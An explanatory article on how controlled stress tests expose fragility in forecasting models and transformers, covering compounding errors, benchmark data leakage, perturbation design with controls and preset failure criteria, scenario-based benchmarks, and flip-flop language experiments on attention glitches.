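# Stress-testing sequence prediction models: how controlled experiments find fragility, and what the results say about trust

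## What sequence prediction models do and what held-out accuracy leaves untested

A sequence prediction model predicts how an ordered series will continue. The series may consist of words, moves in a game, hourly electricity demand or the temperature over a city. Chatbots rely on such models, as do the forecasts grid operators use to schedule power stations. Developers usually judge a model by its average error on data held out from training. In a stress test, the evaluator changes a condition, such as the length of the sequence or the quality of the sensor readings, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

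### Predicting the next element

We write the series as x(1), x(2), ..., x(t). The model receives a stretch of this history, called its context, and predicts x(t+1). The true value of x(t+1) is the target.

When the elements are symbols from a fixed list, such as letters or word fragments (tokens), the model outputs a probability for every symbol on the list. The usual score is log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, a p of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits, and a p of zero gives an infinite loss, so log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average log loss over a large body of sequences is low. This average cannot always reach zero. For example, if a fair coin generates the sequence, no predictor can average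 below 1 bit per toss.

A forecaster is a sequence prediction model that predicts future numerical values, giving either a single value or a range for each. The common scores for single values are mean squared error, the average of (target − prediction)², and mean absolute error, the average of |target − prediction|. An error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1 under mean squared error, and ten times as much under mean absolute error. Ranges can be checked by counting how often they contain the target, which should be about 80% of the time for an 80% range.

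### When predictions become inputs

A model that predicts one step can produce a long forecast by running repeatedly, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next step. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) calls this the recursive strategy. The direct strategy instead trains a separate model for each future step, and a multi-step model outputs all the future steps at once. Text generators are recursive. They pick a token, append it to the context and predict again.

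During training, a model that predicts recursively predicts each element from the true history, but in use the history contains the model's own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes this gap and tries to narrow it. In an example from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017), the correct sentence is "The cat purrs", but the model produces "dog" as the second word. It must then continue from "The dog", although the standard training loss only scored the third word after "The cat".

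*LeapTS* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far such a slip can grow. Let ε be the most that a single step can go wrong from a correct history, and λ the factor by which one step can stretch an error already present. After P steps the total error is at most

ε × (λ^P − 1) / (λ − 1), for λ greater than 1.

With ε = 1 and λ = 1.1, the bound is about 16 after ten steps and 57 after twenty. If λ is 0.9 instead, the bound never passes 10, because each step shrinks the error carried over from the step before.

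The distant future is harder for any predictor, so rising error at long range does not prove that errors compound. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) avoids this problem in its test of a model of stock-market messages. It compares the distributions of true and generated continuations of 4,096 held-out contexts at each position. For a perfect model, the gap between them would not grow. The gap grew 3.1-fold between the first 25 messages and the last 25 of a 500-message run, while a comparison of real data with real data stayed flat.

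In other models, error grows more slowly. For a model of sparse counts, such as disease cases, *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) derives a bound under which the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. In its development experiments, a version that predicted each horizon directly did worse at every horizon than the recursive version, which feeds its own predictions back in. How much accuracy a model loses by running on its own output therefore has to be measured case by case. The usual held-out log loss doesn't measure this, because it is computed with the true history supplied at every step, so a language model can have an excellent log loss and still drift off topic after generating a few hundred tokens.

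### The kinds of model

The oldest forecasting methods are short statistical formulas that an analyst fits to a single series. Seasonal naive repeats the value from one season earlier, such as using last Monday's demand to predict this Monday's. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older ones less weight. ARIMA predicts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, and Theta combines a trend line with smoothing. These methods need little computation, and on some data it is very hard to find a more accurate model.

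A recurrent network processes the series one element at a time, updating a fixed-size list of numbers that summarises the series so far. Information from early elements tends to fade with repeated updates. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network counters this with gates, which are learned controls on how much of the summary to keep, overwrite or pass on at each step.

A transformer keeps the whole context available. Its central operation, attention, computes a weight for each available position and takes the weighted average of the information stored at those positions. The weights depend on content, so a word a thousand tokens back can influence the prediction as directly as the most recent word. Large language models and many recent forecasting models are transformers.

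Pretrained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, follow the same approach as language models. Developers train one network on many unrelated series of numbers, and users apply it to a new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos turns scaled values into tokens and predicts those tokens. Google's TimesFM works on short blocks of consecutive values, and Salesforce trained Moirai to fill in masked blocks.

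### What one average measures

A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training data perfectly and still predict new data badly. Developers therefore split their data, fit the model on one part and score it on the other. They can hold out whole documents when the data is text. They usually split forecasting data by date, training on earlier data and testing on later data, because a random split would leave the neighbours of many test points in the training set. The held-out error is a fair estimate of the error on new data from the same source.

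Held-out accuracy is also a single number. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that fifteen years of forecasting benchmarks have all measured average loss over some test distribution. Any such average weights the error in each condition by that condition's share of the cases, so a condition that makes up 1% of the data gets a weight of 1%, however important it is to the user.

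Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand is tested on 1,000 days. Its error is 1 on each of 990 ordinary days and 50 on each of 10 storm days, so its average error is (990 × 1 + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = 1.49. A second model has an error of 1.6 every day. The first model has the lower average error, but its error on storm days is about thirty times larger. Which model is better to buy depends on how much harm a bad storm forecast does.

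The ranking depends on the choice of score and on how many storm days fall in the test period. Under mean squared error the order reverses, with the first model scoring about 26 and the rival 2.56. Under absolute error it reverses if the test period contains 13 storm days instead of 10. If storms struck independently with a 1% chance each day, about one test period in five would contain at least 13.

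Real forecasts show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues point to the COVID-19 lockdowns, when well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, cite a traffic-forecasting evaluation in which the overall error was 3 miles per hour but errors at transitions between traffic regimes were near 11. Scoring only the storm days does not solve the problem. Training slides from DHIS2, a health-data software project, describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which an evaluation restricted to rare extremes can make an accurate model look poor and favour one that predicts extremes too often.

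Storms are one example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained or tested on. Shift is common and often harmless. Bishi and colleagues ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM on nine shifts in road traffic, including from weekdays to weekends and from peak to off-peak hours. The models did as well as before or better in seven of the nine. This is partly because both models rescale their input by its own mean and spread, so a weekend that only halves the traffic looks much like a weekday after rescaling. On one traffic flow dataset, however, weekends raised the error by up to 29%.

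A model is fragile if its performance drops a lot after a change that is small or foreseeable in use. Weekends are foreseeable, so the 29% loss counts as fragility if one considers it large. A held-out average over the whole week would have made the loss look smaller by including five weekdays.

### Test data inside the training data

All of this assumes that the model was not trained on the held-out data. An analyst who fits ARIMA to one series can ensure this by fitting only to data from before the test period. Users of a pretrained forecaster mostly cannot, because developers take training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks.

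*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the datasets used by 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Almost no dataset is therefore a fair test for all of them. A dataset used to train one model may still be a fair test for another, so the result does not imply that 94% of published scores are invalid. Overlaps are hard to find from dataset names. For example, "Elecdemand" in one widely used archive is a subset of another dataset there, "Australian Electricity Demand", with its values divided by 1,000.

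How much overlap between training and evaluation data improves a score is less certain. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment with two versions of Moirai, one of which had 0.1% of the evaluation data in its training set. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. But the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, and the published table gives six identical pairs of values for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. It is believable that overlap lowers the measured error, but these figures are not a reliable estimate of how much.

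Their own experiment isolates a subtler route, in which the test series is never in the training data but closely related series are. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a mixed collection that included seven stock indices, and asked it to forecast an eighth, the American S&P 500, through 2020. In one version the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through the COVID-19 crash. Up to the first of May, the mean absolute error over ten training runs was about 217 for the first version and 190 for the second, which had the lower error in eight of the ten. After that, the two versions performed equally well. The 12% gain is modest, but only about 1,600 of more than 205,000 training values contained the extra information, which no forecaster working in February 2020 could have had.

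In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can detect which datasets six pretrained forecasters had been trained on. Low error is weak evidence, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. They therefore trained each model briefly on the dataset and measured how fast its error fell relative to how far its parameters moved, expecting a model to need little adjustment to fit data it had already absorbed. They used four reference models with no pretraining on time series to gauge how easy the dataset was in itself. The best version of the method reached a correlation of 0.125 with the models' documented training sources, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.044 for error alone. Incomplete documentation may explain some of the disagreement, but the method is still a weak detector.

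It is safer to test on data that did not exist when the developers released the model. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had thirteen forecasting methods predict seven groups of series from 1 January 2026 onwards, after the release of every pretrained model in the comparison. The pretrained models won five groups, beating the best statistical method by as much as 28% on weekly Wikipedia page views. Theta ranked first on Danish electricity, though not clearly ahead of the leading pretrained models, and on exchange rates the test could not distinguish any method from seasonal naive. Leakage therefore does not fully explain the advantage of pretraining. Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the type of data. Wikipedia page views dominate the training data of TimesFM, and its lead over the Chronos models was clearly larger on Wikipedia than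 elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat this as only a modest association.

They also checked how often each model's 80% ranges contained the target, which a ranking by average error doesn't measure. Averaged over the seven groups, the ranges of all six pretrained models contained it less than 80% of the time, 71% in the worst case, while Theta's contained it 89% of the time.

Data published after a model's release no longer provide a clean test once a newer model has trained on them. Zhao and colleagues consider stress tests created at evaluation time a more reliable safeguard, because the altered version of a series was not in the training data even if the original was. This safeguard can fail when the evaluator alters only the input and keeps the original continuation as the target, since a model that has memorised the series may still recognise it and reproduce the ending.

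## Designing a controlled stress test

A stress test's result can be meaningless if the evaluator hasn't decided beforehand which claim the test addresses, what the right answer is under the changed condition, and how large an error counts as failure.

### Start with a claim that could be false

Suppose a utility wants to know whether its demand forecasting model will stay accurate when a large factory connects to the grid. "The model is robust to sudden jumps" is too vague to test, because it leaves out the size of the jump, the time since it happened and the amount of extra error the utility can accept. A testable version is "24 hours after a permanent 5% jump in demand, the model's mean squared error for the next day is at most 10% above normal." An evaluator who doesn't specify the claim before testing can try many perturbations and then present whichever result looks most striking.

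The claim also determines what to measure. Ledolter, in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that a single wrong reading barely moves the forecasts unless it occurs close to where the forecast starts. The estimated ranges around the forecasts are much more sensitive, because the wrong reading makes the series look noisier than it is. A model could therefore pass a test of its single-value forecasts but fail one of its ranges.

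### Choose a series whose right answer is known

One way to know the right answer is to generate the series from a known rule. *FinStressTS* (2026), a set of stress tests for financial forecasting, generates artificial asset returns this way, so the true probability distribution of the next value is available for any history. Board games also provide known answers, because their rules determine which moves are legal. The alternative is to alter a clean recording of a real series. This offers realistic detail, but nobody knows the best possible forecast, so the evaluator can measure how much the error rises but not how much of the rise a better model could have avoided.

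In a simple artificial series, for example, hourly demand follows a fixed 24-hour cycle plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A model that predicted the cycle exactly would have a mean squared error of 1, because the noise is unpredictable. The model under test repeats the last 24 hours. Its mean squared error is 2, because the forecast contains yesterday's noise and the target contains today's.

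### Make one change and give it a parameter

The perturbation should alter only one thing. If two things change together, such as the level of the series and the number of missing readings, the evaluator can't tell which caused the extra error. The perturbation's strength should be measured in units that users of the forecast understand, such as hours or megawatts. In the example, the evaluator raises the last k hours of the context by 20, so k is the time since the jump. The evaluator should report k because, as Ledolter found, the same disturbance can be harmful near the start of the forecast but harmless further back.

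A controlled stress test should change only the perturbation, but software can break this rule without the evaluator noticing. A program that generates artificial series draws random numbers for both the series and the perturbation. If they come from the same stream, switching the perturbation on can also change the underlying series. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing generators with built-in perturbations do not guarantee against this. The paper's open-source library gives the series and each type of perturbation separate random seeds, and assigns the seeds even for perturbations that are switched off.

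They used the library for a test much like the one in the example. They generated artificial monthly series of 144 values, and then the same series with one lasting jump of three times the typical standard deviation. The two versions were identical up to the jump. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of each version:

- Seasonal naive lost accuracy only if the jump fell within the last season it copied, or later.
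- AutoETS, which automatically selects an exponential smoothing formula and fits it to the whole history, lost a little accuracy after any jump at least six months old. It handled a six-month-old jump far better than the other two methods.
- NHITS, a neural network that saw only the last 18 months, was almost unaffected by older jumps and strongly affected by newer ones.

The two versions differed only in the jump, so these differences come from how each method uses history. Comparing series with jumps to unrelated series without them could not have shown this as clearly.

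### Decide whether the target changes too

In the example, the evaluator has raised the last k hours of the context by 20 but has not yet said why. Demand may have risen and will stay high, in which case the target is also 20 higher. Or the meter may have developed a fault, and true demand will continue as before.

The forecaster repeats the last 24 hours in both cases, so the last k hours of its forecast are 20 too high if the meter was faulty. The squared error in those hours is 400 higher on average, and over the whole day the mean squared error is

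2 + 400 × k / 24.

If demand really rose, the raised hours are correct and the other 24 − k hours are 20 too low, so the mean squared error is

2 + 400 × (24 − k) / 24.

| Hours raised (k) | Demand really rose | The meter was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 402 | 2 |
| 6 | 302 | 102 |
| 12 | 202 | 202 |
| 18 | 102 | 302 |
| 24 | 2 | 402 |

At k = 24, the same forecast from the same input counts as either a complete recovery or the largest error in the table, depending only on what the evaluator assumed about the world. If evaluators report only that they raised the last 24 hours by 20, readers can't interpret the score.

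The choice of target can also reverse a comparison between models. A second forecaster might predict each hour's demand as the average for that hour over the last ten days. At k = 24, only one of the ten days is raised, so its forecast rises by 2. If the meter was faulty, its mean squared error is about 5, compared with 402 for the forecaster that repeats yesterday. If demand really rose, its error is about 325, compared with 2 for the forecaster that repeats yesterday.

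Statisticians have long made a similar distinction. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, traces it to a 1972 paper by Fox, who separated additive outliers from innovation outliers. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) explains that an additive outlier directly contaminates only one observation, while the effect of an innovation outlier carries over into later ones. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous value plus noise, and an outlier raises the latest observation by 20. That observation looks the same with either type of outlier, but later values differ. After an innovation outlier, the next value is 18 higher than it would have been, and the one after that is 16.2 higher. After an additive outlier, later values are unchanged.

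*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models in which the evaluator states how a change to the input should affect the model's answer. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same. For example, replacing one place name with another should not affect whether a model classifies a review as positive. In a directional expectation test, the answer should change in a specified way. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answer for the original text in either test, because both tests only compare the model's answers before and after the change.

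Sometimes the context doesn't contain enough information to tell a real jump from a meter fault. Suppose the two are equally common and look identical. The best forecast under squared error is then a rise of 10, which has a mean squared error of 101 in either case. If 90% of such jumps are real, the best forecast is a rise of 18, and its mean squared error averages 37 across the two cases. A model needs other information, such as a second meter, to get an error close to 1 in both cases. A model that follows every jump will look excellent if the evaluator tests only real jumps, but broken if the evaluator tests only faults. For example, *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original target even in a scenario it calls a regime transition, so a model that follows the new regime fails.

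### Test several severities

An evaluator who tests only one severity can miss how the error changes with severity. At k = 12, the forecaster's error is 202 whether demand rose or the meter failed. Only the other rows of the table show that the error falls as k increases in one case and rises in the other. Testing several severities can also locate the point at which a model becomes unusable, which is one of the stated purposes of *FinStressTS*.

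Severity needs a scale that is comparable across series. In the library by Sprangers and colleagues, the default spike is ten units high, which is enormous for a series that varies by 1 and negligible for one that varies by 1,000. Expressing the spike in standard deviations solves this, but users may find megawatts easier to understand, so it is best to report both.

The range should also include values that occur in use. Almost any model will fail if the perturbation is large enough, so that alone doesn't make a model fragile. If the largest jump on record is 5, a failure at 20 matters little to the utility.

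### Add controls

The most basic control runs the same model on the same series from the same starting point, but without the perturbation. Without this control, the evaluator may blame the perturbation for errors on a stretch that was always hard to predict.

It also helps to test a harmless perturbation of the same size. In the example, the evaluator could raise the whole context and the target by 20. The forecaster that repeats yesterday would still have an error of 2. If another model does as badly here as it does after a sudden jump, its problem is probably the unfamiliar level of the values, and the evaluator shouldn't conclude that it can't handle sudden change.

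The ideal predictor shows how much of the error was avoidable. At k = 0 in the table, demand jumps just as the forecast begins, and the forecaster's error is 402. No model could have predicted the jump from the context, so this error is very weak evidence about the forecaster's quality.

Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, build their method around this control. Let μ be the average of the possible future values, given what the evaluator knows when the forecast starts, and let v be their variance. Then

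expected squared error = v + (forecast − μ)².

The variance v is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect forecaster with the evaluator's knowledge. The other term is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the best one. If the noise variance in the demand example rises from 1 to 4, the error of the ten-day average rises from 1.1 to 4.4, and 3 of the 3.3 added points come from v. The error of the forecaster that repeats yesterday's value rises from 2 to 8. Half of that increase comes from v, and the other half arises because the forecaster copies yesterday's noise.

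Lin and colleagues first checked their method on cases with known answers. When they compared identical data, the measured change was zero for every model and random seed. When they increased only the noise, the method attributed all but 0.2% of the extra error to v. When they hid the latest observation from a model, it attributed all of the extra error to the distance from μ. They then tested 24 forecasters on series that switch between regimes. When the switches became more frequent, 14 of the 24 had a higher squared error even though their forecasts had moved closer to μ. Error alone would make these 14 look worse at forecasting.

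In some of these tests, the evaluator calculates μ using facts about the generator that the models aren't given. A model can then be far from μ because it lacks information, even if it makes the best possible use of what it has. In the demand example, a predictor given the meter's status has an error of 1, while one without that information can't average below 101 when the meter is equally likely to have failed or not. Comparing a model that lacks this information with the better-informed predictor would make the model seem much worse than it is.

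Finally, comparing a model with a naive forecaster shows whether the model is worth using at all. Sprangers and colleagues trained small networks on artificial series and tested them on M4, a collection of real series from a forecasting competition. With only a few dozen observations per series, these networks had up to 34% lower error than the same networks trained from scratch on the real data. But a simple method, either AutoETS or seasonal naive, had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations of data frequency and history length. A 34% gain over another learned model is therefore not in itself a reason to use either model. The networks were very small and untuned, so the result doesn't show that simple methods beat large pretrained forecasters.

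### Fix the failure criterion beforehand

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down which score to use and what value counts as failure. For the utility's claim, failure could be a mean squared error above 2.2 at k = 24, which is 10% above the normal value of 2. The forecaster that repeats yesterday passes if demand really rose and fails if the meter was faulty. The section on counting failures covers how many series and repeated training runs a reliable verdict requires.

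Experiments by Sprangers and colleagues show how a rule set in advance can prevent an unsupported conclusion. Networks pretrained on artificial series did better when the real history was short, and networks trained from scratch did better when it was long. The researchers wanted to know what determines the crossover point: the number of observations, the number of seasonal cycles, or the length of the history relative to the forecast. They decided beforehand that the winning measure must place the crossover at a similar value for all data frequencies, with a spread below 25% of the average and no more than half the runner-up's spread. History relative to forecast length did best, but its spread was 41%, compared with 49% for the runner-up, so it failed both requirements and no measure won. The number of seasonal cycles, which they had expected to win, came last. Without the rule, they could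 easily have announced that history relative to forecast length explains the crossover.

A related danger is confirming a pattern on the same data that suggested it. Lin and colleagues explored their results on ten random seeds, picked five patterns, and fixed the expected direction of each before testing them on three new batches of ten seeds. Only one pattern was clearly confirmed in every batch. At long range, faster switching moved the forecasts of a fixed group of four models closer to μ. The researchers also expected an effect in this group at short range, but the new results went in the opposite direction in all three batches.

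Some scores are unsuitable because the perturbation changes how they scale the error. The mean absolute scaled error divides a model's error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast within the context. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that such scores can mislead when the context contains a jump. In the demand example with ten days of context, a jump of 20 in the last day raises the divisor from about 1.1 to 3.2. The same forecast error then scores about 65% lower, which makes the model look better. Sprangers and colleagues avoided this by using the divisor from the unperturbed series for both versions.

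### Reporting error by scenario

In their position paper, Zhao and colleagues propose organising forecasting benchmarks around this kind of test. They classify existing robustness tests by whether the evaluator samples a disturbance at random or constructs it deliberately, and by whether the disturbance has structure across time and variables. Random noise and random gaps are sampled and unstructured. Adversarial attacks, which search for the small change to the input that does the most harm, are constructed but unstructured. Tests on data from a later period or another place are sampled and structured. The shift in these tests is real, but the evaluator can't vary its strength. Zhao and colleagues argue that tests which are both constructed and structured are largely missing, although many real failures have this kind of structure.

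One of their examples is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Record heating demand, frozen power plants and failed sensors were all linked. Independent noise can't reproduce such an event, because the noise by definition has no links across time or between variables.

They therefore want each test case to include the altered input, the target, the operation that altered the input, its parameters and a difficulty score. If Θ stands for the parameters, the result of the benchmark is no longer one average. It is a function,

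error(Θ) = the average loss over test cases with parameters Θ.

The table for the demand example is a small function of this kind, where Θ consists of k, the size of the jump and the reason for it. A grid operator can use such a function to look up the error for the conditions they expect. To compare two models overall, they also need a separate estimate of how often those conditions occur.

Zhao and colleagues set four requirements for the parameters. A domain expert must be able to interpret them, which rules out quantities such as the step size of an adversarial attack. Experimenters must be able to combine them, for instance to test a demand surge together with a sensor failure. They must describe the mechanism of an event, from what triggers it to how it spreads and fades. The test must get steadily and predictably harder as their values increase.

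The last requirement is hard to meet because difficulty depends on both the cause of the change and the model. In the demand example, a larger k makes the task easier for the forecaster that repeats yesterday's value if demand really rose, and harder if the meter failed. In the test by Sprangers and colleagues, a six-month-old jump did little harm to AutoETS but much more to NHITS. A single difficulty score can't order the cases correctly for every model, so plotting error against the physical parameter is safer.

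They also propose varying changes in the process separately from faults in the observations. During a power grid emergency, for example, demand may follow a new pattern while the monitoring system loses data. A good test would include four versions: no change, the new pattern alone, the missing data alone, and both together. The evaluator can then see whether the combination does more harm than the two problems separately.

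The case for adding new tests is stronger than the case against existing ones. Random noise can't represent a linked chain of failures, but a model's performance under noise might still predict how well it handles such a chain. Testing this would take experiments, and the position paper contains none.

### Objections to the framework

Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. One is that pretrained forecasters will eventually have seen enough storms, lockdowns and blackouts to handle the next one. They reply that the failures that matter are new by definition. This goes too far, since sensor freezes and winter storms recur, and a model could well learn from earlier cases. They argue more convincingly that correct predictions of every past crisis wouldn't show whether a model had learned how such crises develop or had memorised the ones in its training data. An evaluator can test this by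 changing the size and timing of an event.

Another objection is that developers will train their models on the published scenarios. Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the types of parameter but keeping some combinations secret. This would catch a model that had only learned particular test cases, but not one trained on thousands of outputs from the same generator. Such a model might handle new combinations well and still fail on a real event that the generator doesn't imitate.

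The most serious objection to invented failures is that they are only a researcher's idea of real ones. Zhao and colleagues answer that a scenario is valid if it preserves the relevant structure, even if it never happened. They add that real disasters are too rare to provide enough test cases, and that developers of self-driving cars already rely on constructed scenarios.

Evidence from self-driving cars gives this answer some support. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the middle of the road. They varied when the pedestrian starts to cross, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. They then repeated selected cases on a real test track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, compared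 with 6.7% of the cases that were safe in simulation. The simulation therefore helped predict where the real car would fail. But the 62.5% comes from only eight runs of a single scenario, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 90%. The simulator also contained a detailed copy of the test track, built from laser scans and photographs, and few forecasting scenarios represent the real system so closely.

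Self-driving car researchers also disagree about how much such tests prove. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists open questions about when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards and how the realism of the simulation affects safety claims. In their models, neither scenario tests nor ordinary test driving is better in all conditions. The standard use of scenario tests in one industry is therefore weak evidence that they are sufficient in another.

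Evaluators can also easily leave out important structure by accident. Sprangers and colleagues generated artificial hourly series to train their networks, and set every periodic component to the correct period of 24 hours. But few of the series had a noticeable daily cycle. On a scale where 1 means the daily cycle explains all the variation around the trend, the typical artificial series scored 0.03, and the real M4 series scored 0.92. The networks did badly on real hourly data, and adding daily and weekly cycles to the training series reduced their error by 43% to 63%. These series were training data, but an evaluator who invents test data can make the same mistake, and there may be no later failure on real data to reveal it.

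Evaluators need historical records even when they invent their scenarios, so they can check that the size, duration and side effects of the invented events are similar to those of recorded ones. *What If TSF* (2026) tests how models respond to scenarios described in text. It compares the change a model makes to its forecast with what happened in matched real cases, because a model can predict the right direction and still be far off on the size. Evaluators can't make these comparisons for events with no close precedent. A test based on such an event can still reveal a weakness in the model, but passing it is weak evidence that the model would predict the real event well.

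## Testing rare and longer sequences

A model can have almost no held-out error even if it has learned only an approximation that agrees with the rule behind the data on ordinary sequences and fails elsewhere. An evaluator can check for this by testing the model on data where rare sequences are common, or on sequences longer than any in the training data. The rule stays the same in both cases, so the evaluator still knows the right answers.

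### A language that needs one bit of memory

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested rare sequences with an artificial language named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit after it. The bit after i (ignore) has no effect. The bit after r (read) must equal the stored bit.

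The string "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid because the only write stored a 0, but "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is invalid because the latest write stored a 1.

Every string starts with a write and ends with a read, and the generator picks the other instructions at random. The bits after w and i are also random, so no model can predict them. Liu and colleagues therefore scored only the bits after r. The rule fully determines these bits, so every error is avoidable.

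The training strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. The researchers then tested the models on two sets of unusual strings of the same length:

- 100,000 sparse strings, with 98% ignores and 1% each of writes and reads.
- 3,000 dense strings, with 10% ignores and 45% each of writes and reads.

Each set contained about 350,000 reads. All of these strings are possible under the training distribution, but most are extremely unlikely.

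The sparse set is a hard test because many of its reads come long after the last write, which rarely happens in the training data. The probability that none of the last 100 instructions was a write is about 0.00003 (0.9^100) when 10% of instructions are writes, and about 0.37 (0.99^100) when 1% are. Of the roughly 4.2 million reads in the transformers' training data, only about 70 would have followed 100 instructions without a write. An ordinary held-out set of 1,000 strings would contain 0.4 such reads on average, so it would probably contain none. The sparse set contains about 93,000 among its 354,000 reads.

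In the dense strings, the last write is nearly always close by, but a typical string contains about 115 writes, compared with 26 in training.

### Transformers make sporadic errors

Apart from a few that trained badly, the transformers made no errors at all on ordinary strings. On the sparse and dense strings, most of them made occasional errors. The error rate differed widely between training runs with identical settings, and even between different moments of the same run. (The section on counting failures covers how to test models that vary this much.)

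A single-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. It had 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million in the study's standard transformer, and trained on a twentieth as many strings. By the calculation above, it would have seen only three or four reads with a gap of more than 100 instructions. The training data were therefore enough to learn the rule. An LSTM applies the same update at every step, so once it has learned to keep its summary unchanged through an ignore instruction, it can do so any number of times.

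Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task for any fixed length. The transformers failed because training didn't reliably find that solution.

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Penalizing models for spreading attention over many positions, which they call attention sharpening, cut errors about tenfold. Randomly blanking out half of the numbers that represent each symbol during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. No change of this kind reliably eliminated errors on both sparse and dense strings. More training on ordinary strings improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones, and model size had no consistent effect.

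Including sparse and dense strings in the training data was by far the best remedy, but still only 6 of 25 runs had no errors. The developer also has to know in advance which rare sequences matter, and after training on them can no longer use them to test how the model handles rare sequences.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a handful of errors in 350,000 reads should count as a fault, because larger computations repeat such memory steps many times. If each step fails one time in 1,000, a computation with 1,000 independent steps finishes without an error only 37% of the time. However, the test provides little evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use, since that depends on how common long gaps are there.

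### How attention can miss the latest write

A transformer can answer a read by attending to the latest write and copying the bit stored there. Liu and colleagues propose two explanations for why this sometimes fails.

One is that the attention is too diluted. A transformer computes a score for each position, and the position's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all positions. If the scores always lie between −s and s, then the largest possible weight on any one of T positions is

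1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−2s)).

With s = 4, this is 0.85 for 512 positions, 0.37 for 5,000 and 0.06 for 50,000. Even when the model strongly favours the right position, thousands of others with small weights can together outweigh it.

Dilution doesn't always cause an error. If the positions with ignored bits add nothing to the weighted average, only the writes compete. This could explain the errors on dense strings, which have 115 competing writes instead of 26 at the same length.

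The other explanation is that the attention is concentrated, but on the wrong position. The model has to score writes above other instructions, and recent writes above older ones. Suppose it gives a position 10 points for being a write, plus 0.05 points for each step further along the string, and attends only to the position with the highest score. It picks the latest write until that write is 200 positions back. Beyond that distance, the most recent position scores higher even though it isn't a write. A smaller bonus for recency would delay this failure but also make two neighbouring writes harder to tell apart.

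Liu and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer transformer that represents each position with a number proportional to it. For the model to work at every length, one product of its internal weights must be exactly zero. In a long enough sequence, a positive product gives a recent non-write a higher score than an old write, and a negative product gives an old write a higher score than a newer one. Nothing in particular about training would make the product exactly zero.

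They also observed this failure directly in a small model trained on strings of 500 symbols and tested on one of 834 with only two writes. Early in the string, the model attended to the latest write, but later its attention drifted to recent positions that held no useful information. Attention sharpening doesn't prevent this, and some sharpened models attended confidently to a write near the start of the string that later writes had replaced. These observations of small models show that both mechanisms are possible, but not how many of the errors in the main experiment each one caused.

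### The same test in plain English

Liu and colleagues also translated the task into English. "Alice turns the light on" was a write, "Bob eats a banana" was an ignore, and the model had to say whether the light was on or off. They showed five language models, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B, a short example and then tested each on 500 sequences of each length. The larger models tended to do better, but all of them got worse as the sequences got longer.

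These models are now of historical interest. The researchers suggested that such failures, which they call attention glitches, sometimes cause language models to contradict their own context, but they didn't test this. A language model can fail the light-switch task for other reasons, such as not understanding the task from the example, so falling accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

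### Newer architectures

More recent designs do much better on the flip-flop task. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that transformers using either ALiBi or NAPE, two methods of encoding position, solved both the sparse and dense versions almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues had also tried ALiBi, and found that such fixed encodings helped on dense strings but gave no clear benefit on sparse ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that solves the task almost perfectly could still make the rare errors that the 2023 study was designed to count.

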